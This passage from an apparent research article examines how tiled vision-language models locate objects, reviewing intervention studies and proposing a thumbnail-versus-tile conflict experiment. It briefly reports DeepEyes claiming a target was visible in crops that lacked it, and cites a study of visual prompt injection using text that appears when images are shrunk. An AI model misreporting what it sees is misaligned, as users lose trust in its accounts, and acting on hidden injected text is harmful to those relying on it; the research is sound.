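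Suppose the original row is red, green, blue and the counterfactual row is blue, green, red. The researchers replaced the tokens of the red square on the left of the original with those of the red square on the right of the counterfactual, and replaced the blue square's tokens in the same way. Every position kept its colour, but the outer squares' tokens now came from the opposite side. If the model gets the order from those tokens, its answer when asked what is left of the green square should change from red to blue.

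Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer, but swapping them together with strips of the surrounding background did. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the larger swap worked on the projector's output and at every layer of the language model up to layer 24. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it worked from layer 1 onward but not on the projector's output alone, probably because this model also feeds encoder features into its early language layers.

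Unlike in the other models, the strip swap changed Pixtral's answers only in layers 8 to 17, and only weakly for some vertical arrangements. Its language model therefore apparently determines the order itself.

Cui and colleagues also copied the vector at the last position of the prompt from a counterfactual run into the original run. The counterfactual had different colours and a question about the other side of the picture. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the vector had no effect before layer 20. In layers 20 to 22, it made the model name the colour on that other side of the original picture. From layer 23, the model named the colour on that side of the counterfactual picture instead. The model therefore seems to identify the side in question before it retrieves the colour there.

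The researchers found the second mechanism in the title when they removed the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 percent, where guessing gives 33. Swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now did change the answer, because the language model had partly worked out the order itself and stored it in those tokens.

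None of these tests involved a thumbnail, so applying their results to tiled models is an inference. The paper lists a single square grid of tokens per picture for each model, from 12 by 12 in the Qwen models to 16 by 16 in Gemma.

### A copy wider than its object

If tiled models work the same way, they may locate a cup partly from tokens that don't overlap it. Cui and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise position from the squares' tokens, and it also gave the right position for background tokens above and below each square. In Gemma, these tokens formed a strip exactly as wide as the square. The widened masks described earlier add only a ring of neighbouring tokens, so they would miss most of such a strip.

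In the 672-pixel LLaVA-NeXT example, an 84-pixel cup covers 9 of the 72 tokens in its three thumbnail columns and 36 of the 288 tokens in its six tile-map columns. An experimenter who swapped only the cup's 45 tokens might see no change and wrongly conclude that the model ignores position in both views.

Tile borders complicate this further, because a strip that forms in the encoder should stop at the tile's edge. If the cup and the plate are in different tiles, the encoder processes them together only in the thumbnail, so it could record their order only there. In the single-view models, the encoder's signal contained both absolute position and order, while the language model's backup contained mainly order. A tiled model without its thumbnail might therefore have to rely on that weaker backup for objects in different tiles. Comparing pairs within one tile to pairs split across two tiles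 would test this.

### Published tests that come close

No published experiment appears to have fed a tiled model the thumbnail of one picture with the tiles of another. The closest experiments use models that zoom in. Such a model receives the whole picture, selects a region and receives a crop of it as a second image, so researchers can return the wrong crop.

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced every requested crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The table shows accuracy on V* Bench.

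| Model | No crops (%) | Requested crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Random-crop runs that hit the limit on requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

The first three models hardly depended on what the crops showed. The other three did far worse with wrong crops than with none, even though they still had the full image. Part of the drop came from these models often detecting that a crop was wrong and requesting new ones until they reached the limit. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered some of the accuracy, but they still did much worse than with the crops they had requested.

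A second test avoided this problem by keeping everything before a crop fixed and measuring the model's probabilities for the answer options immediately after it. The correct option's lead was its probability minus that of the most probable wrong option. The real crop raised this lead by 0.198 more than a random crop did in Qwen3-VL-8B, and by 0.053 more in DeepEyes. In 64 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's requests, the lead was already above 0.95 before the crop, which left little room for improvement and lowered the overall average. In the remaining requests, the real crop raised the lead by an average of 0.55 more than a random crop did.

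An answer that matches one view doesn't have to come from that view. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, checked what models wrote about a crop immediately after receiving it. DeepEyes reported the target as visible in 98.8 percent of the crops that didn't contain it. It may have found the target in the whole picture, or it may have learned to report the target whatever the crop showed. When the researchers repeated DeepEyes's training, the rate of such reports rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. CodeV made the opposite error for 87.9 percent of the crops that did contain the target, writing that it wasn't visible.

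These experiments differ in two ways from tests where the thumbnail and tiles conflict. The model receives the crop after writing a request for it, and a random crop usually lacks the target rather than contradicting the whole image.

Hybrid images are another way to create a conflict. They combine the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another, so their appearance changes with viewing distance. *Factorized Diffusion* (2024) compares its hybrid images with earlier ones that Oliva and colleagues made by merging two separate pictures. In principle, ordinary preprocessing could turn such an image into a thumbnail and tiles that seem to show different things.

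Thumbnails are probably too large to reveal the hidden content in the hybrid images that researchers have tested so far. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested 11 models on 112 pictures containing hidden words or objects. When asked directly about the full-size pictures, no model recognised more than 5.36 percent of the hidden words or of the hidden objects. After the researchers shrank the pictures, the models recognised between 91 and 100 percent. When one picture was tested at several sizes, all five models could read its hidden text at 32 to 128 pixels, but none could at larger sizes.

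One of the 11 models, DeepSeek-VL2, tiles its input and adds a 384-pixel thumbnail, yet it recognised nothing at full size. Similarly, in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), models recovered text designed to appear when an image is shrunk in 58.75 percent of cases at 64 pixels but only 5.60 percent at 336. In *SMSP* (2026), six models lost more than 65 percent of their accuracy on hidden characters that people recognised almost perfectly.

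### One picture's thumbnail with another's tiles

With an open model, the experimenter can replace one view before encoding. In the design proposed here, picture A shows a cup to the left of a plate, and picture B is identical except that the two have changed places. Both pictures must have the same dimensions, so that they get the same grid and the same number of tokens. The experimenter should edit the exact pixels that reach the encoder, which *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) reconstructs from each model's preprocessing.

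The encoder processes the two views separately, so combining image A's thumbnail with image B's tiles is exactly equivalent to an interchange intervention that replaces B's thumbnail tokens with A's at the language model's input. The whole view moves, so no strip of background is left behind.

The question is whether the cup is left or right of the plate. The table lists the answers expected under the three routes described earlier, along with two other possibilities.

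| Hypothesis | A's thumbnail, B's tiles | B's thumbnail, A's tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail route | Left | Right |
| Tile route | Right | Left |
| Merging by content | Left | Right |
| Merging by place | Right | Left |
| Both views count equally | Either | Either |
| Habit of answering "left" | Left | Left |

Merging needs two rows because tile tokens could match thumbnail tokens by content or by location. If a tile token showing the cup matches the thumbnail token that shows the cup, it picks up the thumbnail's position for the cup, and the answer follows the thumbnail. If it matches the thumbnail token at the same location, the thumbnail supplies only the location and the tiles still determine which object is there, so the answer follows the tiles.

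### Blocking one path at a time

The swap alone can't distinguish merging from the two direct routes, but attention knockout can help. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a standard implementation, which adds −∞ to the attention scores between chosen text positions and the image tokens in every head before the softmax. To block one view in the 672-pixel LLaVA-NeXT example, the experimenter would apply this only to visual positions 0–575 (the thumbnail) or 576–2,927 (the tiles).

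The block has to cover every text position after the image, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the words the model generates, because any position left open could attend to the blocked view and pass its content on.

For LLaVA-NeXT with A's thumbnail and B's tiles, the routes predict the following answers if the model has no backup.

| Route | No block | Text can't attend to thumbnail | Text can't attend to tiles | Tiles can't attend to thumbnail |
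|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail | Left | Lost | Left | Left |
| Tile | Right | Right | Lost | Right |
| Merging by content | Left | Left | Lost | Lost |
| Merging by place | Right | Right | Lost | Lost |

"Lost" means that the answer falls to chance. If the other view works as a backup, the answer should flip instead. This is an advantage of conflicting views over identical ones. A backup that gives the same answer would still hide the loss, so the experimenter should record probabilities as well as answers.

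InternVL puts the thumbnail last, so the final column would block the thumbnail from attending to the tiles, and merged information would reach the text from the thumbnail.

### Controls

A mismatch might lower accuracy even if the two views agree about the answer. To measure this, the experimenter could use a third picture that shows a different cup, plate and table, with the cup on the same side as in A, and combine its thumbnail with A's tiles. If accuracy stays close to normal, the mismatch itself does little harm. The experimenter could also test the third picture with its own thumbnail and tiles to check that the model can answer the question about it.

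A smaller swap that moves only the objects and their strips should be compared with a swap of the same number of random tokens from the same view. Drawing the random tokens from the whole image would favour the tiles, which have most of the tokens.

Reversing the order of the views would help separate a preference for the thumbnail from a preference for whichever view comes last. Neither model family was trained on the reversed order, so accuracy could drop on ordinary pictures, which would make the result hard to interpret. Brief additional training on both orders might fix that, but it would also change the model under study.

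Images that a model receives in only one view show how it behaves when there is no second view to conflict with the first. In InternVL, these are images that get only one tile, such as a 448 by 448 pixel square.

For LLaVA-NeXT, the closest equivalent is the 336-pixel square described earlier, whose two views have identical pixels. Placing the cup and plate in the top half puts them in the same tile. If the model's answers still follow one view when the two conflict, extra detail can't be the reason.

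The order of the options in a question can also bias the answer. Cui and colleagues asked each question about natural photographs twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and required both answers to be correct, which lowers chance accuracy to 25 percent. A conflict test can likewise use both orders and count a trial toward a view only if both answers match what that view shows.

### Views that never disagree in training

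The main objection to this design is that a thumbnail and its tiles always show the same picture in training. A conflict between them could trigger behaviour that ordinary pictures never trigger, as when the zooming models kept requesting new crops. The test would then measure how a model reacts to a contradiction, which may be weak evidence of how it normally combines matching views.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is a general problem. Common interventions often produce internal vectors outside the range that normal inputs produce. Even mixing two normal vectors can produce one. For example, if all normal vectors lie within a circle of radius r, taking one coordinate from each of two points on its edge can give a point 1.41r from the centre. Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't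 affect later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally dormant, in which case it can even produce exactly the answer the experimenter predicted.

Swapping whole views avoids unusual vectors at the language model's input, because every token there comes from an ordinary picture. The combination is still new, so unusual vectors may appear in later layers, where the model combines information from the two views. The library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far an altered vector lies from the normal average, adjusted for the usual spread in each direction, and flags distances above 2. That threshold is too low for vectors with thousands of dimensions, because a normal vector's typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. A threshold based on the distances for held-out ordinary pictures would be better.

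A smaller conflict between the views would stay closer to the training data. The experimenter could move the cup slightly in the thumbnail but not in the tiles, then ask InternVL3.5 for a box around it. If the cup moves 20 pixels to the right in an 896-pixel picture and the centre of the box moves 12, the thumbnail's weight is 0.6. A thumbnail token covers 56 pixels of that picture, so a 20-pixel shift is less than half a token wide. Repeating the test with larger shifts would show whether the weight stays constant. If it changed abruptly at some distance, the model would probably be handling large conflicts differently from small ones, and the results of the full swap would not apply to ordinary pictures.
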